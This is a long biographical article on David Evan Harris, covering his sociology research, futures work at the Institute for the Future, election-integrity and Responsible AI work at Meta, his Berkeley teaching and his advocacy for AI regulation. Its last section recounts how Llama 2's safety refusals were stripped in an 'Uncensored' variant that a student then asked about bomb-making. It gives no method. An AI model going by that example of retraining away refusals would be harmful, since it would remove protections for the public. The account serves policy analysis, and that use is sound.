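# David Evan Harris: career from the Institute for the Future to Meta and UC Berkeley

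## Who is David Evan Harris, and what did he do before he joined Facebook?

David Evan Harris is an American who trained as a sociologist, teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, and argues for laws to regulate artificial intelligence. He spent ten years in futures research, which uses scenarios, expert opinion and early signs of change to study possible futures, more to inform decisions than to predict. In 2018 he joined Facebook, later Meta, where he managed researchers working on elections, online harassment and the fairness of AI systems. He left in 2023. According to Tech Policy Press' *David Evan Harris*, his posts since then include senior advisor for AI and elections at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University. His career is of interest because he argues for regulation after working on safety inside a company that such laws would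 apply to, and because he came to that company from sociology and futures research, with no background as a programmer.

### Education and first research

Harris grew up in Silicon Valley and went to Berkeley, where he designed his own major in the political economy of development and environment. He received his BA in 2003, according to his Flickr profile. Personal Democracy Forum's *David Evan Harris*, a speaker's biography for a 2014 conference on technology and politics, also lists a minor in forest science.

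He held two student posts in Washington, both related to his degree. In 2000 he was an intern at the White House Council on Environmental Quality, which coordinates federal environmental policy. He also worked as a confidential assistant, a government title for an aide to a senior official, in the Natural Resources Division of the Office of Management and Budget, which prepares the president's budget. CITRIS's *David Evan Harris*, a biography on the site of a University of California technology research center, names both posts but does not describe the duties. This account of the posts relies on Harris's own biographies.

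From 2004 to 2007 Harris lived in Brazil as a Rotary Foundation scholar and studied for a master's degree in sociology at the University of São Paulo. His dissertation, *Você vai me servir* ("You will serve me") (Harris, 2008), compared how employers in Brazil and the United States hire, deal with and talk about their domestic workers. He used ethnography, observing people and talking with them at length in their own surroundings, and added a history of domestic work in the two countries and a study of its economics. He placed relationships between employers and workers on a spectrum from "traditional" ties of affection, rooted in pre-capitalist society, to impersonal, businesslike ones. He argued that much of the occupation's development was a movement toward the businesslike end.

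Harris did not recommend moving domestic service further from favor toward contract. He thought this would not by itself help the workers, because it left alone the economic policies and habits of thought that were driving more women into the occupation. He believed only collective action could change those. On his Flickr profile, Harris announces a book with the same title as his dissertation from Editora Alameda, a São Paulo publisher. Searches for the title lead only to the dissertation, so the book may never have been published.

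### The Global Lives Project

While he was a student, Harris also had the idea for the Global Lives Project, a nonprofit video library of films that each record 24 continuous hours in one person's life. In 2002, his third year of college, he spent eight months studying development in Tanzania, India, the Philippines, Mexico and the United Kingdom, mostly living with host families. He learned a good deal about economics and politics, he recalled in the Creative Commons interview *The Global Lives Project* (2009), but what stayed with him was the daily life of the households. Marina Gorbis, who directed the Institute for the Future, writes in *Socialstructing empathy and human experience*, a book excerpt the institute published, that Harris was also prompted by an email. It described the world as a village of one hundred people, of whom one had a college degree and thirty-three had no clean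 water, and hardly anyone he knew resembled the villagers.

Filming began in 2004 with James Bullock, a San Francisco cable car driver. The aim was to film ten people "roughly representative of the world's population". With help from an economist and a geographer, the early volunteers chose six criteria: world region, population density, gender, age, religion and income. Each completed film filled one slot under each criterion, and the next subject had to fit the slots that remained. According to GOOD's *Think Globally, Record Locally*, the people chosen this way included a 13-year-old schoolgirl in a Malawian village, a 23-year-old hip-hop singer from a São Paulo favela and an 18-year-old postcard seller in Hampi, India.

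Ten people can represent humanity only roughly. Each stands for nearly 700 million others, and the United States, with under five percent of humanity, took one of the ten places. Elimination also balances each criterion separately, so the ten may include the right numbers of women and villagers but the wrong number of women in villages. Volunteers shaped the list too. Malawi and Japan were added when two doctoral students wrote to Harris and offered to organize shoots there. Harris told Creative Commons that "roughly" was probably the most important word in the phrase, and he described the project as artistic and educational, with no scientific ambition.

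By early 2009, the project had spent only about $60,000 in four years. It had more than 250 volunteers, and Harris worked part-time for minimum wage.

The volunteers disagreed most sharply about licensing. Global Lives released its footage under a Creative Commons license that lets anyone copy and alter the material for noncommercial purposes, provided they credit it and share the result on the same terms. Harris, who admired open-source software, wanted to drop the noncommercial condition, but several of the filmmakers resisted. The director of the Malawi film feared that someone would re-edit the footage of the 13-year-old in a demeaning or sexual way. He accepted the existing license only because a harmful version would probably need a commercial distributor to reach a large audience, which would give the project legal grounds to demand its removal. A vandal had already added vulgar Spanish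 subtitles to one of the Japanese videos. Harris came to see that the filmmakers had good reason to resist and stopped pressing for the change. Years later, in his arguments about openly released AI models, he returned to the question of what a publisher can still do about misuse once anyone may copy and alter a work.

All ten films premiered in an exhibition at the Yerba Buena Center for the Arts in San Francisco. Long Now Foundation's *Global Lives Project Opening Celebration* (2010) lists the exhibition's dates as February 26 to June 20, 2010. It drew more than 20,000 visitors. Harris wanted large projections because visitors to earlier trial installations had often stayed half an hour or longer, which few people do on a website. He also wanted the films to show ordinary days. When activists proposed more dramatic subjects, he answered "we want boring!", as quoted in Long Now Foundation's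 *The Global Lives Project* (2010).

A later series, *Lives in Transit*, followed ten transport workers. The Podbean podcast page for a talk Harris gave at Harvard in February 2018 lists nine countries for the series, including Vietnam, Turkey, Colombia and Canada, and describes the footage as unedited. His employer was one of the sponsors.

### The Institute for the Future and its methods

The Institute for the Future, where Harris worked, is a nonprofit research group in Palo Alto, California, that studies long-term change for companies, foundations and governments. It was founded in 1968, with a Ford Foundation grant, by former researchers from RAND, an American research organization that grew out of military planning after the Second World War. According to the institute's *What We Do*, they wanted to bring RAND's methods to business and the public sector. The Wilson Quarterly's *Has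 Futurism Failed?* traces two other forecasting organizations, the Futures Group and the Hudson Institute, to the same departures from RAND.

The oldest of the methods, Delphi, pools expert opinion. Olaf Helmer, one of the institute's founders, developed it at RAND in the late 1950s to replace what he called the "haphazard intuitive gambles" of lone futurists, a phrase repeated in the Institute for the Future's *Our Future History*. An organizer usually puts the same questions to each expert separately, then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them. The experts may then revise their answers, which tend to converge after a few rounds. Anonymity gives a famous or forceful expert less influence than in a meeting. In 1964 RAND put questions about medicine, space, artificial intelligence and weather control to 82 specialists. RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions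 for the Future?* (2020) reports that many of their predictions came true, and cites artificial organs as an example. But RAND was evaluating its own work, and the method can also lead experts to agree on a wrong answer.

Collecting signals is looser. The Institute for the Future's *What We Do* defines a signal as a small or local innovation or disruption that could grow and spread, such as a product, a policy, an event, or a newly noticed problem. A trend already has enough cases to measure, and an indicator usually tracks the center of a society, whereas signal collectors look at the margins, hoping to see change earlier. Their rate of false alarms is high because most signals never spread.

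Scenario planning assumes that no single forecast deserves full trust. Planners choose important forces that are hard to predict, write several consistent stories about how those forces might play out, and ask how a present plan would fare in each. The Institute for the Future calls the sequence in its workshops foresight, insight and action. Participants consider alternative futures, work out what these mean for their own organization, and then agree on steps. The fair test of a set of scenarios is whether the people who used it made better decisions, which is hard to observe. Nobody can score scenarios as right or wrong the way they can a prediction. Harris, who lists all three methods among his specialties, now teaches a Berkeley course on scenario planning.

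### His decade at the institute

CITRIS lists Harris as research director for the whole period from 2008 to 2018, but earlier documents give him other titles. In the 2009 GOOD article, one of the institute's research directors called him an "affiliate researcher", and in 2014 his title was "social change agent". He probably became research director after that. An undated staff list on StratML, a collection of organizations' strategic plans, also gives his title as research director.

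His job as social change agent was to bring an activist's perspective to the institute's research and to find organizations, especially social movements and charities, to work with it. He wrote on poverty and inequality, geopolitics, social movements and new media. He was also on the core team of the Ten-Year Forecast, the institute's main publication since 1978, which is meant for readers in many industries. The *2017 Ten-Year Forecast*, from his later years there, set out nine "urgent futures", or major causes of volatility, and urged organizations to ask how they knew what they thought they knew.

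His other core team, the Governance Futures Lab, designed and prototyped new forms of government. The lab ran a workshop at the 2014 Personal Democracy Forum. According to the Institute for the Future's *Governance Futures Lab heads to Personal Democracy Forum 2014* (2014), participants worked on subjects from the government of Mars to a just redesign of the National Security Agency.

Harris's best-documented contribution to the lab is a forecast built from signals. In *Leapfrog Democracies @ Personal Democracy Forum*, Harris (2014) asked whether the newest democracies might overtake the old ones, much as some poorer countries had skipped landlines and gone straight to mobile networks. His signals were Tunisia's new constitution, with its guarantees on health care and workers' rights, Estonia's online voting, and a plan in Ecuador to build an economy on freely shared knowledge. He suggested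 that countries without old systems to protect might innovate more freely. More than half of Estonia's voters cast their ballots online in the 2023 parliamentary election, but Tunisia's president suspended parliament in 2021 and replaced the constitution in 2022. A country without entrenched institutions can adopt good rules quickly, but it can also lose them quickly for the same reason, a risk that the telephone comparison tends to obscure.

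App4Gov was more playful. In *Open Source Government?*, a chapter for the Dutch development organization Hivos, Harris imagined a phone app running for the US Senate in California. Constituents would decide every vote it cast, in public, so that campaign donors would have nobody to influence. Harris called it a thought experiment and an "artifact from the future", the institute's term for an invented object that makes a possible future concrete enough to argue about. The design has an obvious gap, because the app would need to know who its constituents were and keep out paid or fake participants. Harris's teams later studied a similar problem at Facebook.

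### Catalysts for Change

Harris worked on Catalysts for Change, a Rockefeller Foundation project that combined the institute's methods, and co-wrote a journal article about it. The project was meant to find out what could help poor and vulnerable people improve their lives, and whether large numbers of the public could add to professional forecasters' answers.

Work began in 2010 with newsletters from the Searchlight network, a group of organizations that watched for emerging changes around the world on the foundation's behalf. The institute's staff built a public database of signals from two years of these newsletters, then used it to draw a map. The map showed four "catalysts", or starting points for change: new evidence, new capacities, new rules and new stories. *Catalysts for change* (Vian, Chwierutt and colleagues, 2012) explains that each catalyst contained four zones for action and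 one central challenge.

The map then became an online game, which ran for 48 hours in April 2012. Players posted hopeful or critical ideas on short "cards", and other players could reply by building on an idea, opposing it, adapting it or asking a question. Players earned points when they built on one another's cards. *Catalysts for Change* (2012), a report on the game by the Institute for the Future, lists Harris as one of the 32 guides who steered the discussion and marked the most interesting cards. It also lists Global Lives as one of the partner organizations that recruited players.

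According to the report, the game drew 1,616 players from 79 countries and produced 18,207 cards. One exchange began with the suggestion that courts seal the records of minor offenders who could not find work, moved on to sports academies as a way to reduce crime, and ended with the idea of prisoners playing games to solve local problems. Other players proposed barter systems, time banks in which people trade hours of labor, and a public store of data on which anti-poverty efforts work. The guides marked 764 cards, about four percent, as "super interesting". The institute's staff later distilled the whole collection into 25 "zones of innovation", which the Institute for the Future's *Catalysts for Change Project* presents as new ways to create resilient and equitable communities.

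Vian and colleagues concluded that the project demonstrated a way to join expert foresight with ideas from the public on a global scale. The numbers support part of this. People in many countries took part and answered one another. Half the cards drew a reply, and 102 chains ran past a hundred cards. Other figures are weaker evidence than they first appear. The count of 1,616 players matches the report's total for registrations, so fewer people may have posted anything. The article's "global reach" of 160,000 views appears to be a count of Twitter impressions, a third of which came from the institute's own account.

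It is also unclear how many of the players were poor. The platform worked only in English, although guides translated for Spanish speakers, and players needed an internet connection unless they attended one of four in-person sessions in Ghana, South Africa, India and Peru. Hopeful opening cards outnumbered critical ones by more than two to one, and only about 18 percent of replies opposed the idea they answered, in a game that awarded points for building on other people's cards. A format like that produces ideas well but does little to filter out bad ones, so the guides and the institute's staff had to sort them.

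## What was his work at Facebook and Meta, and how did it end?

Harris testified under oath at a Senate hearing on September 17, 2024, that he had worked at Facebook and Meta from 2018 to 2023. In *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris*, Harris (2024) wrote that he worked on the Civic Integrity and Responsible AI teams and "helped lead" efforts to combat election interference, protect public figures and drive research on ethical AI systems and AI governance.

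According to CITRIS, he spent close to five years at the company and also worked on social impact. He managed both quantitative and qualitative researchers. *David Harris*, his contributor biography at Just Security, gives his title as research manager. Most of what is known about the order of his jobs comes from his mid-2024 interview on The Data Diva Talks Privacy Podcast.

### From petitions to election interference

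Harris recalled in the interview that until about 2015 he believed phones with cameras would make the world better, because people could use them to record abuses of power, organize and take part in politics. He changed his mind because of the Brexit vote, Russia's interference in the 2016 US election, and the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy took Facebook users' data. He also credits the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci's book *Twitter and Tear Gas*, which describes how authoritarian leaders can sometimes use social networks better than activists do.

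He said he decided in 2016 that he wanted to work inside Facebook, because he saw little momentum for regulating it and thought its decisions might determine the future of democracy. He probably remembers events as closer together than they were, since Tufekci's book came out in 2017 and Cambridge Analytica became a major scandal only in 2018.

Harris had a little experience with AI by then. In 2017, at the institute, he had led a workshop on AI ethics for a large hardware manufacturer. The big questions at the time included whether a self-driving car should protect its passenger or a pedestrian, and how biased software might affect prison sentences and loans.

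Harris started at Facebook as a researcher on its civic engagement team, which built tools for taking part in politics. He worked on Town Hall, which helped people contact their elected officials, and Community Actions, a petition tool. During 2018, he came to think that Facebook needed to clean up its platforms more than it needed new tools for organizers. The company moved most of the team, including Harris, to Civic Integrity.

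He stayed there until sometime in 2020, then joined Social Impact, where he again worked on products for social movements and for nonprofits that needed volunteers. His last team was Responsible AI. He also became a manager, but did not say when.

### What the work involved

The day after Harris's hearing, Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, told another Senate committee that the company's election integrity rules prohibit false information about when, where and how to vote (Clegg, 2024, *Testimony of Nick Clegg*). In the United States and some other countries, Meta also rejects ads that discourage people from voting or declare victory too early.

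Harris said he built a research program on what Facebook called "at-risk countries", which were in danger of civil war, genocide or election interference. Many were too dangerous for Facebook to open an office in or even send staff to, which must have made the research harder for Harris, who was trained in ethnography. The work was highly confidential, and he felt able to describe some of it only because Frances Haugen, a colleague on Civic Integrity, had leaked thousands of internal documents.

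Coordinated inauthentic behavior is Meta's term for groups of accounts, some fake and some real, that work together to mislead people about who they are or what they are doing. The best-known case is the Internet Research Agency, a company in St. Petersburg whose employees posed as Americans before the 2016 election. Investigators look for signs of deception, such as a network of fake accounts that hides its operators. According to Clegg, Meta acts on that deception regardless of who the operators are or what they write. It then removes the accounts, publishes a report and shares technical traces with others. Between 2017 and September 2024, Meta removed more than 200 such networks and published over 6,000 traces of a single Russian campaign, Doppelganger. Harris's App4Gov thought experiment had left the same problem unresolved.

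The protection of activists, journalists and politicians covers both harassment and hacking. Clegg's testimony includes an example from after Harris's time at Meta, when a small group of accounts in Iran appeared to be targeting political and diplomatic officials on WhatsApp. Users reported the messages, Meta's security staff investigated and blocked the accounts, and the company warned law enforcement and the US presidential campaigns.

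Harris counts his election work as work on AI. One set of algorithms chooses which posts a user sees first, and another helps choose who sees an ad. The people who interfered in 2016 were trying to exploit both.

The second set also caused Facebook's most prominent AI fairness problem. In 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development accused the company of enabling housing discrimination. Advertisers could exclude groups of people from seeing a housing ad, and Facebook's software could skew the audience even when an advertiser wanted a broad one. The Justice Department took over the case and settled it in June 2022. Meta agreed to build a system that compares the people eligible to see a housing ad with those who see it, by sex and estimated race or ethnicity, and adjusts delivery to narrow the gap. Harris said the lawsuit was a big concern for the Responsible AI team, where he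 managed researchers on fairness and inclusion. He did not say what part, if any, they had in building the system.

He also managed a group on AI governance and accountability. Governance determines who must review an AI system before release, what they check, and who is responsible for the result. A *New York Times* article that Harris attached to his testimony describes such a review at Google. In December 2022, after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google's top lawyer told a council of executives that the company would go ahead with its own chatbot. A color-coded chart separated risks that required countermeasures from those that minimum safeguards could control, and a "green lane" sped up approvals. The example suggests that a company can weaken its review process while keeping it in place, by requiring faster approvals.

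Toward the end of his time on Responsible AI, Harris tried out Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from text. He and his colleagues also considered how people might use such programs and large language models to manipulate elections.

### What a research manager decides

A research manager hires and supervises researchers, helps choose their questions and methods, and presents their findings to the people who build products and write policies. The manager can recommend changes, but product leaders, policy staff and executives decide whether to make them.

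Facebook had three ways to limit harm in its News Feed: it could remove a post, reduce the number of people who saw it, or inform readers by adding context. In the portfolio *Product Highlights*, another former research manager at Facebook writes that this research "helped shape" how the company reduced and informed. The manager is claiming to have influenced decisions that other people made. Harris's phrase "helped lead" is equally open to interpretation. Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher who testified alongside him, said that responsible AI and trust and safety teams across the industry are "usually left out of the room" when companies make critical decisions about a technology (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2024).

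Success in this work is also hard to prove. Soon after Harris joined Civic Integrity, an acquaintance told him that they never joined teams like that because the best possible result was that nothing happened, which nobody can put in a performance review. Harris also heard of people being asked to show that their work had led to fewer public relations emergencies.

Outsiders have the same difficulty judging Harris's own record. No research paper, company document or interview with a colleague appears to show what he personally found or changed at Meta. The available accounts come from Harris himself, and they agree with one another and fit the known history of the teams. The leaked documents may include some of his research, though he has not pointed to any.

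### What became of the two teams

Facebook dissolved its Civic Integrity team in December 2020, a month after the US presidential election. In Tech Policy Press' *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen and WSJ Reporter Jeff Horwitz Reflect*, Haugen recalls that she contacted Horwitz, to whom she later gave the documents, the same day. Facebook denied disbanding the team. Guy Rosen, its vice president for integrity, said in 2021 that the company had merged the team into a larger central one so that it could use methods developed for elections in other areas, such as health.

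At least some of the staff continued related work. Matt Motyl, a senior researcher on Civic Integrity before the 2020 election, later studied COVID-19 in Meta's Social Responsibility unit, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Matt Motyl*. But Haugen told the New Statesman that many of the employees who had worked against misinformation before that election had quit.

The Responsible AI team lasted longer. In June 2022, Meta broke up its central AI organization and moved the team into Social Impact. Harris worked for both teams, but he has not said whether he switched before or after the merger.

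Three months later Meta closed a team with a similar name, Responsible Innovation, whose job was to consider the possible downsides of its products. Taylor (2022), in *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*, noted that a Meta vice president had talked up the team only a year earlier. Harris does not list it among his teams, and its closure is not evidence about Responsible AI.

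Meta cut about 11,000 jobs in November 2022 and announced another 10,000 cuts in March 2023. ABC 17 News' *‘It’s an especially bad time’* quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, as wanting "a more optimal ratio of engineers to other roles", a goal that worked against social scientists. Both rounds cut people from the team that had countered misinformation in the 2022 midterm elections, according to a July 2023 CNN report summarized by the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction.

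Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. The company said that in their new groups, the members would continue to work on preventing harms from AI, according to Reuters' *Meta moves members of its Responsible AI team to other groups*. TweakTown's *Meta dissolves its team focussing on responsible AI development* reports that some went to the AI infrastructure team, a more technical posting. A spokesperson promised that they would still support "relevant cross-Meta efforts" on responsible AI (quoted in O'Donnell (2023), *Meta sheds dedicated Responsible AI team in human resources re-shuffle*).

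Harris told the Senate in September 2024 that "those two safety teams do not exist". He was right about the teams, but listeners could easily have missed that the work continued. Clegg told senators the next day that about 40,000 people at Meta worked on safety and security, and that the company had spent more than $20 billion on it since 2016. He described continuing work on nearly everything Civic Integrity had covered, along with new labels for AI-generated images.

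Clegg's figures do not fully address Harris's argument. Meta has elsewhere counted some 15,000 content reviewers among the 40,000, and applying the rules to individual posts is a different job from researching whether the rules work. The total would look much the same if Meta had let go of every researcher who studied elections. A separate team also has a leader who can argue for its priorities, and staff scattered among product groups may lose that even if they all keep their jobs. Nobody outside Meta can easily check how much the dispersed staff still did.

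Clegg had praised Meta's network of independent fact-checkers as the largest of any platform, but in January 2025 the company announced that it would end the program in the United States. Later that year it cut staff who reviewed its products for risk. An executive told employees that "we don't need as many roles in some areas", according to Entrepreneur's *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*. A spokesperson said the changes reflected the maturity of the risk program and that Meta would keep its compliance standards high.

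### How he left

Harris may have lost his job in the 2023 layoffs, and accounts of his career often connect his departure with them, but the evidence shows only approximately when he left.

In his sworn statement, Harris said he left Meta in 2023. He told The Data Diva Talks Privacy Podcast that he had been out of the company for about a year and a half. That interview probably took place in June or July 2024, since he mentioned notices Meta had sent to European users "last month" and testimony he expected to give in August, which would put his departure around the start of 2023. He had left by June 29, 2023, when he introduced himself in *What happens when open source AI falls into the wrong hands?* (Harris, 2023) as a former researcher on Meta's Civic Integrity and Responsible AI teams.

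He therefore most likely left Meta in early 2023, between the two rounds of layoffs, although "about a year and a half" could also fit the spring round. That would be months before the company broke up Responsible AI. He may also have left Civic Integrity before it ended, since he says only that he was on the team until sometime in 2020.

At the Senate hearing, the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, said that all four witnesses had left AI companies over concerns about the companies' commitment to safety. This was true of William Saunders, who testified that he had resigned from OpenAI because he lost faith in its decisions. Blumenthal then asked whether the witnesses shared another former OpenAI employee's criticisms of that company. Saunders and Mitchell answered, but another senator took over the questioning before Harris had answered. Hendrix records no statement by Harris that he resigned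 over safety, and Harris gave no reason for leaving in the podcast interview. Whether he resigned or Meta laid him off is undocumented.

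## What does he do at UC Berkeley, and which other posts has he held since 2023?

Harris teaches at UC Berkeley's Haas School of Business. He began teaching at Berkeley while he was at the Institute for the Future, before he joined Facebook. Short biographies can suggest that he went there after Meta, because they put Berkeley in the present tense and Meta in the past. Wikipedia keeps pages for university courses whose students write for the encyclopedia, and these list Harris as the instructor of Berkeley courses from 2016 to 2019. In the fall of 2019 he taught a course on technology and politics while working on Facebook's Civic Integrity team.

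His current rank also suggests that he taught at Berkeley before 2023. CITRIS lists him as a continuing lecturer, a rank that normally requires 12 semesters of teaching in the same part of the university. Someone who first taught at Berkeley in spring 2023 could have completed only eight by the end of 2026, so Harris must have taught at least four semesters before that spring. It is unclear how much he taught between 2019 and his departure from Meta.

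### What a continuing lecturer is

Lecturers at the University of California work under a contract negotiated by their union, UC-AFT. The contract defines a lecturer as a qualified person "whose services are contracted for certain teaching duties" and who is not under consideration for a professorship, according to UC-AFT's *Unit 18 MOU 2021 2026* (2024). "Unit 18" is the official name for the group of teaching staff the union represents. The contract runs from December 3, 2021, to June 30, 2026, according to UC-AFT's guide to it, *Unit 18 MOU*. That period covers the end of Harris's time at Meta and his first three years after it.

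A new lecturer usually gets an appointment of a year or less. After 12 semesters, or six years, the university can make the appointment continuing if it still needs the courses and the lecturer passes an "excellence review", as UC Merced's *Unit 18 Lecturers* explains. The continuing appointment starts in the 13th semester. UC Santa Cruz's *Campus Academic Personnel Manual* describes it as an appointment to teach "for an indefinite period of time".

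A continuing lecturer has more job security than most teachers outside the professorial ranks, but does not have tenure. A university can generally dismiss a tenured professor only for serious cause, but it can lay off a continuing lecturer or cut the lecturer's hours when it no longer needs the courses. The next rank, senior continuing lecturer, does not bring tenure either, and UC-AFT notes that it does not guarantee specific teaching assignments.

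The university judges professors largely on their research. Under the contract, lecturers are expected to teach well, advise students and follow current thinking in their subject, but they are not required to publish. They are also not members of the Academic Senate, the body through which professors share in running the university. Just Security, an online forum on law and security, calls Harris a "faculty member" at Haas in its newer profile of him. The term does not imply that he is a professor, because the contract also uses "faculty" for lecturers, though that use does not change the word's meaning elsewhere in the university's rules.

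The contract also covers lecturers under the university's academic freedom policy, which gives Harris some protection when he criticizes technology companies. It lets lecturers take outside work that does not interfere with their university duties or use time they owe the university, so he could hold a job at Facebook and, later, many advisory posts.

### Chancellor's Public Scholar

Harris's other Berkeley title, Chancellor's Public Scholar, began as a teaching award. In *Blum Center Applauds Newly Appointed Chancellor’s Public Scholars*, an article from Berkeley's center for the study of poverty, Flores and Voss (2013) reported that two of the center's staff had received the title for 2014. Each was to design and teach a new course in which students worked on projects with community groups. The award came from the American Cultures Engaged Scholarship program, which the university's American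 Cultures Center and public service center ran together. The courses also counted toward a requirement in American social history and issues that every Berkeley undergraduate must meet.

One of the two recipients, environmental engineer Khalid Kadir, planned a course on the social causes of problems that look purely technical. His students would work with groups dealing with air pollution and contaminated soil in Richmond, California, and with unsafe drinking water in the Central Valley. The other, Sean Burns, planned a course in which students would help document the history of Bay Area social movements. Kadir was a lecturer and Burns directed student programs, so recipients did not have to be professors to hold the title.

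In 2013 the award was for a specific year and course. Harris has used the title since at least 2023, and it still appeared in his newer Just Security profile, whose photograph the site uploaded in August 2026. Either the university has renewed his award or it now grants the title for longer. It is not documented which of his courses the award supports. Judging only by its name, Social Movements & Social Media seems closest in subject to the 2014 courses.

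### His courses

CITRIS lists four of his courses: Civic Technology, Scenario Planning & Futures Thinking, AI Ethics for Leaders, and Social Movements & Social Media.

Harris had his Civic Technology students write for Wikipedia, and Wiki Education, the nonprofit that supports such assignments, kept a record of their work. The course was about how social media and related tools were changing politics. Students followed politicians' use of Twitter, Facebook and YouTube during the semester. They also examined tools that promised new forms of democracy, from Pirate Party platforms to participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend part of a public budget. Students were also expected to consider the strengths and weaknesses of these tools, according to the course description in Wiki Education's *Civic Technology (Spring 2018)* (2018).

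Two of the examples, Tunisia's new constitution and Estonia's digital government, were also in the forecast about young democracies that Harris wrote for the institute in 2014. He revised the list of companies and nonprofits between semesters. Wiki Education's *Civic Technology (Fall 2019)* (2019) no longer includes Brigade, a social network for voters that had been sold off in pieces earlier that year, and adds Hustle, which makes software for sending mass text messages.

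In spring 2018, 21 students created 10 Wikipedia articles, edited 61 and added about 40,700 words, or about 1,940 each. In fall 2019, 18 students created one article, edited 29 and added about 53,100 words, or about 2,950 each. The later class seems to have written more about fewer subjects. Both classes added more than 400 references.

Wiki Education also estimates that people viewed the first class's articles 8.75 million times and the second class's 384,000 times. These figures are a poor measure of the students' influence because they count every view of an article that a student edited, even if the student changed one sentence. A few popular articles could account for most of the difference between the classes.

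By the fall of 2019 Harris was also working for Facebook, one of the companies his students were studying. He could teach them about it from direct experience, but much of his work there was confidential, and he had a financial interest in the company's success. He does not appear to have publicly discussed how he handled this in class.

No syllabus for the other three courses is publicly available, but their titles match earlier parts of his career. He practiced scenario planning at the institute and worked with social movements there and at Facebook. He also managed research on AI ethics at Meta, and AI Ethics for Leaders teaches that subject to business students. The Org, an online directory of organizations and their staff, also lists him as faculty at UC Berkeley Executive Education, which teaches working managers.

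Harris is also affiliated with Berkeley's Center for Latin American Studies and, at Haas, with the Center for Equity, Gender, and Leadership and the Business and Public Policy Group. Undergraduates in a research program help him continue the Global Lives Project, the film library he started as a student.

### Outside posts

Of the posts Harris has held since leaving Meta, only his lectureship is clearly a job with contracted duties. The others are fellowships, affiliations and advisory roles. Some may be paid, but their hours and pay are not public. People in such roles typically write, advise or join discussions under an organization's name without working there full time.

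Most of the biographies that list these posts are undated, and they don't all list the same ones. His CITRIS biography includes the International Computer Science Institute and the Psychology of Technology Institute but omits the Brennan Center, CITED and the Centre for International Governance Innovation. His Tech Policy Press biography lists those three but omits the first two. Authors often choose the affiliations that suit a publication, so he may still hold a post that a biography omits.

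| Organization | What it is | Harris's title and work | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Computer Science Institute | Nonprofit research institute in Berkeley | Senior research fellow; his research there is not described | Held by late 2023; no known end |
| Centre for International Governance Innovation | Canadian think tank | Senior fellow; specific duties not described | Probably since October 2023; no known end |
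| Integrity Institute | Professional body for people who protect users of online platforms from harm | Visiting fellow; duties not described | Ended; dates unknown |
| CITRIS Policy Lab | Technology policy group at a University of California research center | Affiliated scholar, also listed as a member of a faculty advisory council | Affiliated by late 2023; no known end |
| Psychology of Technology Institute | Research group on how technology affects people | Senior advisor for AI ethics | Undated |
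| Brennan Center for Justice | Law and policy institute at New York University | Senior advisor for AI and elections | Undated |
| CITED | California Common Cause project on technology and democracy | Senior policy advisor; works on election legislation | November 2023 at the earliest; no known end |

Only the Integrity Institute fellowship appears to have ended. The evidence is that The Org, a directory, describes it in the past tense, but such directories can be out of date or copy one another's mistakes. The Org also gives the October 2023 start date, which appears to be for the Centre for International Governance Innovation post but could be for another. The start date for CITED is more certain, since the project did not exist before November 2023.

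Only the two Berkeley roles have good evidence from as recently as August 2026. Harris may well still hold most of the others, but the undated biographies don't confirm it.

The Centre for International Governance Innovation studies problems that cross borders and advises governments on them. EDGE Funders, a network of grant makers, says the centre works through conferences, publications and public events. The centre is outside the United States, where most of Harris's other posts are.

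Harris advises the Brennan Center's Elections & Government team, according to Just Security. The team had started work on AI before he left Meta. Its senior director, Lawrence Norden, told senators in November 2023 that the center had spent more than a year studying how AI might affect American democracy, with help from technical experts and election officials (Norden (2023), in *AI Insight Forum*). Harris probably brought experience of election work inside a large platform, which lawyers and election officials usually lack.

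His work for CITED is closer to lawmaking. The Org describes the job as working on legislation against the misuse of AI in elections.

Harris's article at Tech Policy Press gives four institutions after his name, but according to its note, these affiliations are listed only to identify him and "do not imply endorsement" of his opinions.

### The AI 100 list

In October 2023 Business Insider included Harris in its AI 100, a list of prominent people in artificial intelligence. University College Cork's *Media coverage*, which records press mentions of its staff, dates the list to October 10. CITRIS's *David Evan Harris named top voice in AI media* announced his inclusion and described the list as naming the field's most influential voices.

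"Media" in that headline refers to one of the list's categories. Business Insider used it for people who were applying AI to new kinds of media or checking that AI's output was accurate, safe and fair. The category also included Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, Elham Tabassi of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and Chris Wiggins of *The New York Times*. Harris belonged more with the people checking AI's output than with those building media products.

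The listing shows that a business publication considered him a notable voice within a year of his leaving Meta. It is weaker evidence of influence, since magazine editors choose the people on such lists by their own judgment. It also came out a month before CITED began, so it cannot reflect his work for the project in the California legislature.

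## How has he tried to influence AI policy, and with what results?

Since leaving Meta, Harris has written articles on AI regulation, met officials, testified in Congress and helped draft state laws. In 2024, California enacted two of the bills he worked on, but a federal judge has ruled against both.

### His argument about open models

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a large language model, to researchers who applied for access. Within about a week someone had posted it online for anyone to download. The Decoder noted that the largest versions still needed hardware that most hobbyists couldn't afford, though organizations could.

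Harris responded in the Guardian that June. According to CITRIS, he warned that people with the right hardware could run LLaMA without safety systems. They could use it to make false content more convincing, or to write scripts for deepfakes, synthetic or altered recordings that make people seem to say or do things they did not.

That December, he developed the argument in *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI* (Harris, 2023), which applies the word "unsecured" to models whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Most people call these open-source or open-weight models. Harris avoided "open source" partly because it refers to licenses, which criminals and hostile intelligence services ignore. His own term is loaded because it makes openness sound like a defect.

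His argument begins with the safeguards available to a company that hosts its own model. The company can refuse requests, limit how much each user generates, watch for misuse, close accounts, and fix weaknesses when users get around the refusals. None of this restrains someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer, and that person can also retrain the model to stop refusing. Meta published Llama 2, LLaMA's successor, with a 27-page guide to responsible use, and other developers soon released "Llama 2 Uncensored". One of Harris's students installed it on a laptop in 15 minutes and asked it how to build a bomb. Harris described the answers as compelling "if not fully coherent", so the anecdote is better evidence that the refusals were easy to remove than that the model was dangerous.

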